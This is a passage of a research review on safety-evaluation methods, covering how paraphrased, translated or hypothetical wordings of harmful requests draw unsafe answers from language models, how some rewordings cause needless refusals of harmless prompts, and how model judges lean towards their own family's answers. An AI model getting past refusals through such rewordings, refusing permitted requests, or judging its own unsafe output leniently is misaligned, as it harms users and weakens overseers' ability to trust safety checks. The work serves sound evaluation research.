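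On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% on the original questions. Its expected accuracy was 73.7%, its strict accuracy 58.5% and its "any" accuracy 85.7%. If these had been safety verdicts, an evaluator who sent only the originals would have reported a failure rate of 23.7%, while the union rate would have been 41.5%. "Any" accuracy is useful in a test of knowledge because one right answer suggests that the model has the relevant fact. It is of little use in a safety test, because a target that refused only one wording in nine would still count as a success.

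Averages can also stay the same while many individual verdicts change. Faghih and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA's original wordings and also when they took its most common result over all wordings. But it went from right to wrong on about 5.7% of the questions and from wrong to right on another 5.7%. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that read pathology slides, where paraphrasing left accuracy unchanged but altered 8–23% of the answers. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), two GPT-4-series models refused more than 94% of the time overall, but small rewordings led to at least one non-refusal on about a third of the prompts that the models normally refused.

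### Five forms of 370 harmful requests

Addepalli and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety training does not always carry over to natural prompts related to the ones a model refuses. Zhou and colleagues measured much more systematically how the form of a harmful request affects models' answers. They took 370 seed prompts from the public collections HarmBench and AdvBench, covering physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing. Each seed appeared in five forms: the original, a back-translation, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models from 2024 and 2025 answered every prompt at temperature 0, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer gave usable harmful content.

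Zhou and colleagues use "paraphrase" to mean the back-translations, which came from Google Translate. Two of the other forms change the language, so they are not paraphrases in the ordinary sense. Only the indirect questions came from a language model. The study is therefore good evidence about changes of form in general, but only indirect evidence about model-written paraphrases.

The table gives the share of seeds with unsafe answers. The mean is a simple average of the published rates for the five forms. The last column is the share of seeds that got a safe answer in the original form but an unsafe answer in at least one other form.

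| Target model | Original | Mean of five forms | Worst single form | Union | Newly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues made 20 comparisons, testing each changed form against the original for each model. Six differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and five of those were decreases in unsafe answers. The exception was Chinese translation for GPT-4o mini, which changed the verdict from safe to unsafe for 24 seeds and from unsafe to safe for two. A typical comparison depended on only 26 seeds whose verdict had changed, so the tests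 could easily have missed moderate effects.

Three of the five models look safer by the mean rate than they did on the original prompts, but all five look worse by the union rate, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate nearly doubling.

The union exceeded the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points. The size of this gap is the informative result. Zhou and colleagues stress that its confidence intervals exclude zero for all five models, but that was almost guaranteed because the union can never be lower than the worst form, and even the smallest gap represents about 12 seeds that failed only in other forms.

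Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap, which is also the hardest to interpret. It refused less often in Chinese than in English (59% against 71%), yet it gave unsafe answers only about half as often (7.8% against 14.9%). About a third of its Chinese answers therefore neither refused nor gave usable help. Perhaps its help was vaguer in Chinese, but Zhou and colleagues also capped answers at 256 tokens, which may have cut some off before the harmful part.

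The judge also checked whether each reworded prompt still asked for the same harmful thing. It found that this was true of 91.9% of the back-translations, 93.8% of the translations and 94.1% of the mixed-language prompts, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions. Turning a request into a hypothetical question is harder than rewording it, so 82.4% should not be read as the general success rate of model-written paraphrases. Loss of intent explains little of the union rate. When Zhou and colleagues dropped the prompts that had lost their intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the rates for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 did not change.

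The closest figures for model-written rewording come from adding only the indirect questions to the originals. The indirect questions exposed a further 4.1% of seeds for GPT-4o mini, 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% for DeepSeek-V3, much less than all four changed forms exposed together.

Responses to harmless requests were about as unstable. Zhou and colleagues put 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a test for needless refusals, through the same procedure. Of the prompts a model had answered in their original form, it refused between 6% and 18% in at least one other form. For DeepSeek-V3 the figure was 18.0%, nearly three times the share of harmful seeds for which rewording produced a newly unsafe answer. The two sets of prompts cover different subjects, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Still, the results look more like general sensitivity to form than a specific weakness in safety training,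 and an evaluator who tests only harmful prompts would miss the needless refusals.

### How much would change anyway

A target might answer the same prompt differently the second time. To separate this from the effect of wording, an evaluator needs a noise floor, the amount of change when the wording stays the same. Zhou and colleagues sent the original prompt five times, to match the five forms, and took the union of the unsafe answers. Although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in their text, none of the 370 verdicts changed, and no verdicts changed for GPT-4o mini either.

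This seems to show that the target's newly unsafe answers to those two models' paraphrases were not random variation. The other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap, have no noise floor.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, got a very different result at the same temperature. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts, also from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices during generation) at each of four temperatures. The verdict changed between seeds on 5–12% of prompts even at temperature 0, and on 13–24% at temperature 1.

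Several differences between the studies could explain this. Larsen's judge chose among refusal, partial help and full compliance, so a slightly more guarded answer could count as a flip. When he merged partial help with refusal, the average flip rate over all 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Copyright requests were another large source of instability. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of them had unstable verdicts, probably because it is unclear whether reproducing a text counts as harm. Few such requests would fit Zhou and colleagues' four categories.

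Larsen ran the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature, and it added some noise by sometimes giving identical text different labels. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer five times for 154 prompts, and the judge labelled those answers inconsistently for nine of the prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B this happened for only one prompt in 643. An evaluator therefore can't reuse a noise floor measured in another study, or even on another target in the same study.

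To separate the effect of wording from random variation, a study can run the original prompts as many times as there are wordings, under the same settings, and subtract the variation between those runs from the variation between wordings. *Ajar* (2026) does this for defences of AI agents, and counts only the change beyond that of an identical repeat run as an effect of wording. Repeat runs matter even more at the higher temperatures that people often use in practice. If a study without them found that 15% of verdicts changed with the wording at temperature 1, all of those changes might be noise.

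### Flips that come from the judge

Repeating the original prompt at temperature 0 is unlikely to reveal a judge's mistake, because the target's answers are nearly alike and the judge will probably make the same mistake on all of them. Paraphrased prompts produce differently worded answers, on which the judge probably won't repeat it.

Comparing Claude's labels with a second judge's gives a rough idea of how many seeds could look newly unsafe by mistake. GPT-4o relabelled 250 of the answers in Zhou and colleagues' study and agreed with Claude on 95.2% of them. The published totals imply that Claude called about seven of the 250 unsafe when GPT-4o did not. If a third of those seven labels were mistakes, about 1% of all answers would be falsely labelled unsafe. If such mistakes were spread at random over the four changed forms of each seed, they would make up to 4% of seeds look newly unsafe,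 compared with the 5.4–13.0% that Zhou and colleagues measured. The true figure may be smaller, because Claude agreed more closely with the human annotator than with GPT-4o. Even so, a person should check the answers behind each newly unsafe seed, which would mean 26 seeds when GPT-4o is the target.

*Guarding the Meaning* isolates the judge's contribution by paraphrasing answers instead of prompts. Qwen 1.5 4B paraphrased answers based on ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset for detecting hate speech. Six guard models (safety classifiers such as Llama Guard 3) then scored each version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). A flip occurs when at least one paraphrase scores on the other side of 0.5 from the original answer. The table groups the original answers by score.

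| Guard model | Flips, score up to 0.25 | Flips, between 0.25 and 0.75 | Flips, 0.75 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The groups behind the first column are probably tiny, so it is weak evidence that a guard model often reverses a confident "unsafe" verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* gives no counts, but many of its percentages are typical of very small groups. To two decimals, Llama Guard 3 8B's 83.33% fits five answers out of six, and ShieldGemma 2B's 53.12% fits 17 out of 32, though multiples of these numbers would fit too. If the first group held six answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to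 97%. By contrast, a rate of 0.06% requires a group of more than 1,500.

The paper's headline averages make this worse because they weight the three groups equally. Llama Guard 3 8B's average flip rate of 44.5% is the mean of the three groups' rates, 50.0%, 83.3% and 0.25%. If nearly all of the answers were in the safe group, as the percentages suggest, the share of all answers that flipped was closer to a few per cent.

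Some of the flips may also be correct. In one published example, a statement that people must return to "their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", and the score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The second version is more hostile, so a good classifier should score it differently. The filter's precision of 64% in its validation test suggests that other paraphrases changed the meaning too. Despite these objections, the finding still holds that confident "safe" verdicts are very stable and others much less so. In a safety test, the judge's errors will therefore tend to cluster in the borderline and unsafe answers, which are the ones that determine the score.

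### How much twenty paraphrases are worth

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate one seed's mean, the chance that a user's wording of the request gets an unsafe answer. Wordings from twenty unconnected users would be independent samples, but twenty paraphrases by one model share vocabulary and sentence frames, so if the target refuses one, it will probably refuse the others.

If every pair of verdicts has correlation $\rho$ and each verdict has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

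$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent verdicts would give, namely

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, twenty paraphrases are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two. With $\rho = 0.1$, twenty are equivalent to about 6.9. Lowering the correlation, for instance by using several paraphrasers or adding human wordings, therefore helps far more than asking the same model for another twenty.

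An evaluator cannot detect this correlation from the verdicts on one paraphraser's output. If the target refuses all twenty paraphrases, it might refuse the request however it is worded, or the paraphraser might have used the same sentence frame twenty times. To tell which, the evaluator has to compare verdicts across different sources of wording. If verdicts vary much more between sources than within one, the effective number of paraphrases is low.

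The formula also applies to the average over all seeds, but there the correlation arises because some requests are easier to get past the target than others, so verdicts on different forms of one seed tend to agree. Zhou and colleagues' averages imply a correlation of very roughly 0.6 between two forms of the same seed. Their five forms would then be worth about 1.5 independent verdicts per seed, and the 1,850 answers from each model would give about as precise an estimate of the mean rate as 550 answers to separate seeds. An evaluator who only wants the overall mean should use more seeds and fewer forms of each for the same number of answers.

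Zhou and colleagues also noticed the correlation. Five independent verdicts at the rates they measured would have given unions of 26–58%, well above the 12–28% they found. Random variation confined to a few borderline seeds would also keep the union low, so this gap doesn't establish their conclusion that the union is not a product of repeated chances. The repeat run is better evidence on this question.

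### Why union rates keep rising

A union rate can only stay the same or rise as the evaluator adds wordings. If each new wording of seed $s$ has an independent chance $q_s$ of getting an unsafe answer, the expected union after $m$ wordings is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_s \big(1-(1-q_s)^m\big).$$

If each wording of a seed prompt has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe answer, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 5% after five wordings, 22% after 25 and 63% after 100. More wordings also raise the chance of at least one judge error or paraphrase that has drifted from the seed's meaning. A union rate (the share of seeds with at least one unsafe answer) from five wordings is therefore not comparable with one from 25, and either is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the number of wordings.

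How fast the union rises depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 285 prompts about everyday choices, such as whether to first move a healthy dog out of shallow water or rescue an e-book reader from it. They counted how often a model attended first to the person or animal, although the object was in more danger. The mean rate was 31.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the union over four repeats, the share of prompts with at least one such answer, was 34.7% for Sol and 35.8% for DeepSeek. Sol nearly always made the same choice on the same prompt, so repeats added little, while DeepSeek's choices varied.

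Zhou and colleagues use a coverage curve to show how many more unsafe seeds are found as more forms are tried. On average over the five models, one randomly chosen form found 53% of the seeds that were unsafe in at least one of the five forms. Two forms found 73%, three found 85% and four found 93%. Zhou and colleagues suggest using roughly three forms.

The curve describes only these five forms. It reaches 100% because the researchers stopped at five. The last form still added 7 percentage points, so there is no sign that the number of exposed seeds had levelled off. That increase also implies that about 35% of the exposed seeds were unsafe in exactly one form. A sixth form would therefore probably have exposed more seeds, which would have lowered every earlier percentage. Five model-written paraphrases could overlap much more or much less than these forms. Evaluators can draw such a curve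 for their own wordings, but they can't use it to estimate how many failures remain unfound.

### Comparing models

An evaluator who mainly wants to know which model is safer may worry less about absolute rates. To measure how well rankings hold when the wording changes, Lunardi and colleagues made 1,000 versions of each of their six benchmarks, randomly picking one of six wordings for each question, and ranked the models by median accuracy. On every benchmark, this ranking agreed with the original with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 (1 means an identical order). But on MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on the random versions, five did about equally well and one did worse.

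A ranking is easy to preserve when the models are far apart, though, and these models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy. Safety evaluators often compare models whose unsafe rates differ by a few points. The ranking can also depend on which rate is used. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the mean over five forms puts the five models in the same order as the original prompts do, but the union over those forms moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from third safest to last.

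Lunardi and colleagues suspect that scores fell because some models had seen the original questions during training. Faulty paraphrases would also lower scores. The seeds in AdvBench and HarmBench are also public, so a developer might have trained a model to refuse their exact wording, and reworded versions would then draw more unsafe answers. There is little sign of this in the mean rates of unsafe answers, which rose only slightly for two models and fell for three.

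A target that complied with every harmful request would have a flip rate of zero, so the flip rate is only useful alongside the mean. Lunardi and colleagues found that, among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), because some weak models gave the same wrong answer to every wording. Among larger models, the correlation was positive (0.79).

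### Results on newer models

Most of these figures describe models from 2023 to 2025. *OpenSafeIntent*, from July 2026, tested 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Each request had five wordings, four of them paraphrases by GPT-5.4. On average, a model was safe on all five wordings for 53.2% of the requests, unsafe on all five for 21.4% and inconsistent on the remaining 25.4%. The union rate was therefore 46.8%.

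These rates are far higher than Zhou and colleagues' because dual-use requests sit near the boundary, where a small difference in an answer can change the verdict. The average also includes small, older models such as Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4 wrote the paraphrases after the main quality checks on the prompts, so some of the inconsistency may come from paraphrases that changed a prompt's meaning.

Li and colleagues tested paraphrases on models from late 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded each of their 285 prompts once, and two model judges accepted 262 of the rewordings. Four target models then answered each accepted paraphrase four times. None showed a reliable change in how often it put the person or animal first. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate went from 14.7% to 11.7%, with a 95% interval for the change of −6.3 to +0.3 points. For Jev 1.13, a model that returns a choice instead of text, the interval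 ran from −22 to +10 points, so the test could have missed a large effect. The intervals are wide because Li and colleagues treated the 34 underlying scenarios, rather than the 262 prompts, as the independent units. That was the right choice because prompts based on the same scenario, like similar paraphrases of one prompt, are not independent.

The paraphrase test compares only average rates and includes no harmful requests, and *OpenSafeIntent* paraphrased only its dual-use prompts. It is still unknown how often rewording a plainly harmful request changes the verdict on a late-2026 model.

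## When a model judges text it wrote

The unsafe rate in a paraphrase test is usually calculated from a judge model's labels, and the judge is sometimes the target itself or another model from the same developer. If that judge labels answers safe that it would flag in another model's output, the target looks safer than it is. Adding paraphrases does not fix this, because the same judge labels all the answers.

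### Telling bias from quality

Self-preference bias is a judge's preference for its own text that remains after accounting for quality. If a judge picks its own answers over another model's 70% of the time, that win rate alone cannot show bias, because its answers may be better 70% of the time.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, turn this idea into a measure. Let $s_J(x, A, B)$ be the probability that judge $J$ picks answer $A$ over answer $B$ on prompt $x$. The judge's own answer is $o_J$, an equally good answer by another model is $o_K$, and the judge compares each of them with the same third answer, $o_R$. The bias is

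$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[s_J(x,o_J,o_R)-s_J(x,o_K,o_R)\big].$$

If a judge picks its own inferior answers 50% of the time and other models' equally inferior answers 45% of the time, its self-preference bias is 5 percentage points. The other 45 points are errors it makes regardless of who wrote the answer.

The difficulty is knowing which answers are equally good. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoid grading the answers by comparing judges with one another. Models from four families judged answers by the same four families, 9,312 times in all. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures family bias, a preference for text by related models. Support is 1 when a judge picks a family's answer in both orders of presentation, 0 when it picks the other answer in both, and 0.5 when its choice changes with the order. The average support from judge $j$ for family $c$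 is

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is the strength of family $c$'s answers in the eyes of all four judges and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from judge $j$ in particular. Comparing a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three gives $\frac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, which mixes quality with bias. Comparing what different judges gave the same answers yields $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and quality drops out. (The factor is 4/3 because the four terms sum to zero, so the other three average minus a third of the one in question.)

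| Family | Judge's support for its own family | Its support for the others | Raw gap | Other judges' support for the same family | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | +16.0 | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | +5.7 | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | +5.6 | 50.9% | +3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 | 42.1% | +7.6 |

Qwen looks heavily biased by the raw gap and Yi not at all, although their corrected gaps are the same. Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and across the four families the raw gap correlated with answer strength at 0.95. As a further check, Awuni and colleagues took 248 comparisons on which two human annotators agreed and added the human verdict to their statistical model, which hardly changed the same-family effect.

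### The summarisation experiment

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They call this ability self-recognition, where "self" means only that the same model wrote and judged the text, not that the model has any notion of itself.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B each summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also included a human summary of each article. In the pairwise test, a model saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person and was asked which was better or, in a separate question, which it had written. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. In the individual test, a model saw one summary and either rated it from 1 to 5 or said whether it had written it.

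GPT-4 picked out its own summary in 73.5% of pairs. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also scored above 50% overall, but Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human-written ones. The models were much worse at recognising their own summaries when shown one at a time. On average, GPT-4 gave a probability of 0.039 that it had written its own summaries, and 0.195 that it had written Llama 2's. Since safety judges usually see one answer at a time, the pairwise figure probably overstates how well they could recognise their own work.

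In the pairwise test, all three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over human ones. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of quality, but they found that two judges' rates of preferring their own text added up to more than 1. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed on quality and GPT-4 picked its own summary 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 would pick its own only 30% of the time. A sum above 1 means that each judge picks its own text more often than the other judge does. For two judges, this measure is the same as the corrected gap in Awuni and colleagues' study. Judges can favour their own text without recognising it, though. A model trained to value short summaries will write short ones and prefer them, whoever the author is.

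To test whether recognizing their own text makes models prefer it, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were over 90% accurate. Across the fine-tuned versions, preference rose roughly in line with recognition, even when the models were trained on one news collection and tested on the other. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers also checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries, and found that judges slightly preferred the ones written before it.

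This is suggestive, but the training used the same format as the preference test, in which the model saw two summaries and replied "1" or "2". The models may have learned to give the number beside their own summary whatever the question was. Training also had opposite effects on the two models' rank correlation between recognition and preference on individual pairs. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 after training on 500 articles, while for Llama 2 it fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

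In a final test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name. Swapping made no clear difference for either model on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on both collections. A label can sway some judges, but this does not show that they infer authorship when there is no label. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence for a causal link and list the lack of a control for quality as a limitation.

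Roytburg and colleagues later added that control. They looked only at cases in which GPT-5 had rated the judge's own summary as the worse of two. GPT-4 still chose its own summary about half the time (49.2% on CNN/DailyMail and 47.2% on XSUM), but it chose other models' lower-rated summaries 18 and 23 points more often. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. On this evidence, the original result came from poor judging of close cases rather than from favouritism.

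The reversal may be partly an artefact. OpenAI developed GPT-5 and both judges. If GPT-5 favours OpenAI's models, the GPT-4 summaries it still rated as worse were probably especially poor, which would push the measured bias below zero. The control also matches summaries only on whether they lost, not on how badly.

### Other explanations

A judge model may prefer its own text because it recognizes the text as its own, but at least three other explanations don't involve authorship.

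**Familiar wording.** Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges favour text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity, so the judge would prefer it without needing to recognise it. Awuni and colleagues found that answers from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. Adding this difference to their statistical model cut the same-family effect by 61%, but the remaining effect was still significant. They rightly don't claim that perplexity causes 61% of the effect. Models from one family have similar training, which makes their text predictable to each other and may also give them similar standards. Adjusting for perplexity would then also remove some of the influence of those standards.

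Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording from the test. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, 30 times, and then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Each model had characteristic choices, and a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection half the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. This advantage fell to nearly zero (+0.003 points) after the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. With those two included, the simplest version of the analysis still found a small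 advantage of 0.18 points.

The result is consistent with most of the bias coming from wording, but it doesn't show whether the cause is familiarity or recognition, because removing the wording removes the basis for both. It is also poor evidence that recent judges assess their own prose fairly, because the judges were not given any prose to assess.

**Better answers.** Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. According to Chae and colleagues, they found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but largely because those answers were better. When a judge gets a question wrong, though, preferring its own answer has to be an error. Roytburg and colleagues reran those tests as well, and compared the judge's choices of its own wrong answers with its choices of other models' wrong answers. The table shows part of their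 results for MMLU.

| Judge | Picked its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | +2.8 points | 173 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | +0.3 points | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |

Across all the experiments, only 10.4% of the apparent bias remained after this correction. None remained for many small judges, but about a third remained for the two large judges in the table. The large models made few mistakes, so their figures are based on only 50 to 60 questions each, but the pattern is unwelcome for evaluators who pick the strongest available judge.

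**Shared errors.** A model that makes a mistake when answering is likely to repeat it when judging. It would accept the mistake from any author, but its own answers are the most likely to contain it. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues restricted the comparison to other models' answers that were wrong in the same way as the judge's. The results were similar but less precise, so shared errors do not seem to explain all of the remaining bias.

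Judges from different model families also share many errors. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges' verdicts with human ones on pairs of answers in seven languages. When one of the five best judges was wrong, another of the five was also wrong 69% of the time, although their overall error rate was 38%. Judges from the same family agreed with each other about as much as judges from different families did (kappa 0.30 and 0.29). Using a judge from another developer may therefore remove favouritism but leave many of the same errors.

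### How common the bias is

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to control for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and both trained annotators and the models themselves scored all the answers. In a simplified form, their regression is

$$\text{judge's score} = \delta_j + \beta_j \cdot \text{human score} + \gamma_j \cdot [\text{own answer}] + \lambda \cdot [\text{same family}].$$

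Here $\delta_j$ accounts for a judge that scores all models generously, and $\beta_j$ for one that uses a narrower range of scores than people do. The self-preference bias is $\gamma_j$, and the family bias is $\lambda$. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Llama 3 8B was biased against its own, mainly because it marked them down for faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference in quality between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only about that large.

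Human ratings do not fully remove the quality problem. Chance-corrected agreement between the annotators was low (0.28), partly because nearly all the answers were good. When the human score is a noisy measure of quality, the regression underestimates the effect of quality and can attribute the rest of that effect to $\gamma_j$. A strong model would then look biased towards its own answers when it had correctly rated them as better.

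*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the DBG score, which subtracts "gold judgments", a stand-in for true quality, from the judge's scores for its own answers. The score still mixes bias with incompetence. If the gold judgments favour a model's answers in 30% of pairs and the model chooses at random, it picks its own answers 50% of the time and appears to have a bias of 20 percentage points. Roytburg and colleagues' comparison with other models' losing answers would show no bias in that case.

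In the broadest survey of individual models, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. The researchers paired answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each model picked its own answer whichever of the two came first, then subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest positive bias (+31 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the largest negative one (−23).

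Scores varied widely among models from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +23 points, an earlier DeepSeek-V3 scored +2, and DeepSeek-R1 scored −10. An evaluator therefore has to measure the exact model that will be the judge.

Some of these values are less certain than they look. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the margin that defined equal quality, so many of the "equal" pairs may not have been equal. A model can also score as neutral because it made few consistent choices. Llama 3.2 3B picked the same answer in both orders so rarely that it had almost no opportunity to show a bias.

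PRIMEAPE reports a more consistent bias. In nine of its 12 pairings of a judge with answers from itself or a related model, the judge favoured those answers by 5 to 11 points more than the annotators and unrelated judges did. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured those of the older GPT-4 by 7, so a judge that favours its own answers does not always favour those of related models.

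Self-preference also depends on what the judge is asked to rate. In PRIMEAPE, it averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but 1.7 for safety. Mikhailov and colleagues cite a similar pattern from Pombal and colleagues (2026), who studied judges that grade answers against a list of written criteria. The bias was stronger on subjective criteria such as tone than on checkable ones such as following instructions.

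### Safety labels

These patterns suggest that self-preference bias should affect safety labels less than quality scores, because a safety judge usually applies a written standard. The PRIMEAPE figure is only weak support for this, because the benchmark contained few of the cases that a safety judge has to decide. It left out refusals, and its annotators rated the two answers equally safe in 94.6% of comparisons. Spiliopoulou and colleagues excluded potentially harmful prompts.

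*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The benchmark has 500 prompts about risks to children, some written as if by a child in distress and others as if by an adult seeking to exploit one. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged the answers and were also among the models tested. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues recalculated every model's failure rate using each judge alone and saw no strong tendency for judges to favour related models.

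That result also comes from the raw comparison, where large differences between models can hide a modest bias. A regression on 7,489 individual verdicts included separate terms for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. It showed that judges were more lenient with answers from their own model family. The coefficient was −0.350, meaning the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower. If unrelated judges would flag 30% of a model's answers, a related judge would flag about 23%.

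Krishna-Kumar and colleagues conclude that this bias hardly affects the comparison between models, and for most pairs they are right. GPT-5.4 failed 58% of the prompts and Opus 4.6 failed 7%, a gap far too large for the bias to close. As a judge, Opus 4.6 carries 70% of the weight in the final score, but it remained one of the safer models when they removed it from the panel. The conclusion is less secure for models with similar results. Gemini, Grok and Kimi had regression coefficients within 0.11 of one another, so with Gemini as the only judge, an effect of 0.35 could put Gemini clearly ahead of the other two.

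The regression cannot establish whether the judges were lenient because of favouritism or a blind spot. Suppose a model does not treat a request to locate a child from a photo as dangerous when the user claims to be a worried relative. It will help, and as a judge it will probably accept that help. It might accept the same answer from any other model, but such answers appear most often in its own output, so the regression records the blind spot as same-family leniency. Either cause makes the reported unsafe rate too low. The remedy depends on the cause, because hiding who wrote an answer can prevent favouritism but cannot correct a blind spot.

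*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of models that play mental health counsellors, reports no sign of self-preference, but its check could not reliably detect it. GPT-4o mini labelled the counsellors' replies as harmful or not, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labelled them again. The two judges agreed on 60% of the replies by GPT-3.5 and 62% of those by Gemini 2.5. The paper argues that self-preference would have produced higher agreement on OpenAI's models. But if GPT-4o mini were lenient with GPT-3.5, it would pass replies that Gemini flags, and agreement would fall. A proper test would count how often each judge was the more lenient, separately for each model family. The low agreement is a bigger problem than any bias. For five of the eight counsellor models it was close to 50%, roughly what the judges would reach by choosing between the two labels at random.

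### Two places where it can enter a paraphrase test

Self-preference bias can most obviously enter through the judge that labels the target's answers. Slight leniency on each answer can have a larger effect on the union rate, the share of seed prompts with at least one flagged answer. Suppose a seed prompt has five wordings, and an unrelated judge has an independent 10% chance of flagging the answer to each. With the 30% lower odds from CAREBench, a related judge would have about a 7% chance of flagging each answer. The chance that at least one of the five is flagged then falls from 41% to 31%. If the leniency comes from a blind spot about the subject of the request, the judge may pass all five answers, and the seed would not count toward the union rate.

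Self-preference bias can also arise when a model checks whether its own paraphrases are equivalent to the original prompts. *PTEB* found no sign of a large bias when Gemma rated its own paraphrases, and whether two prompts make the same request is more a checkable question than a matter of taste. The model could still approve some paraphrases because their wording is familiar, and others because it repeats its original misreading of the prompt when it checks them.

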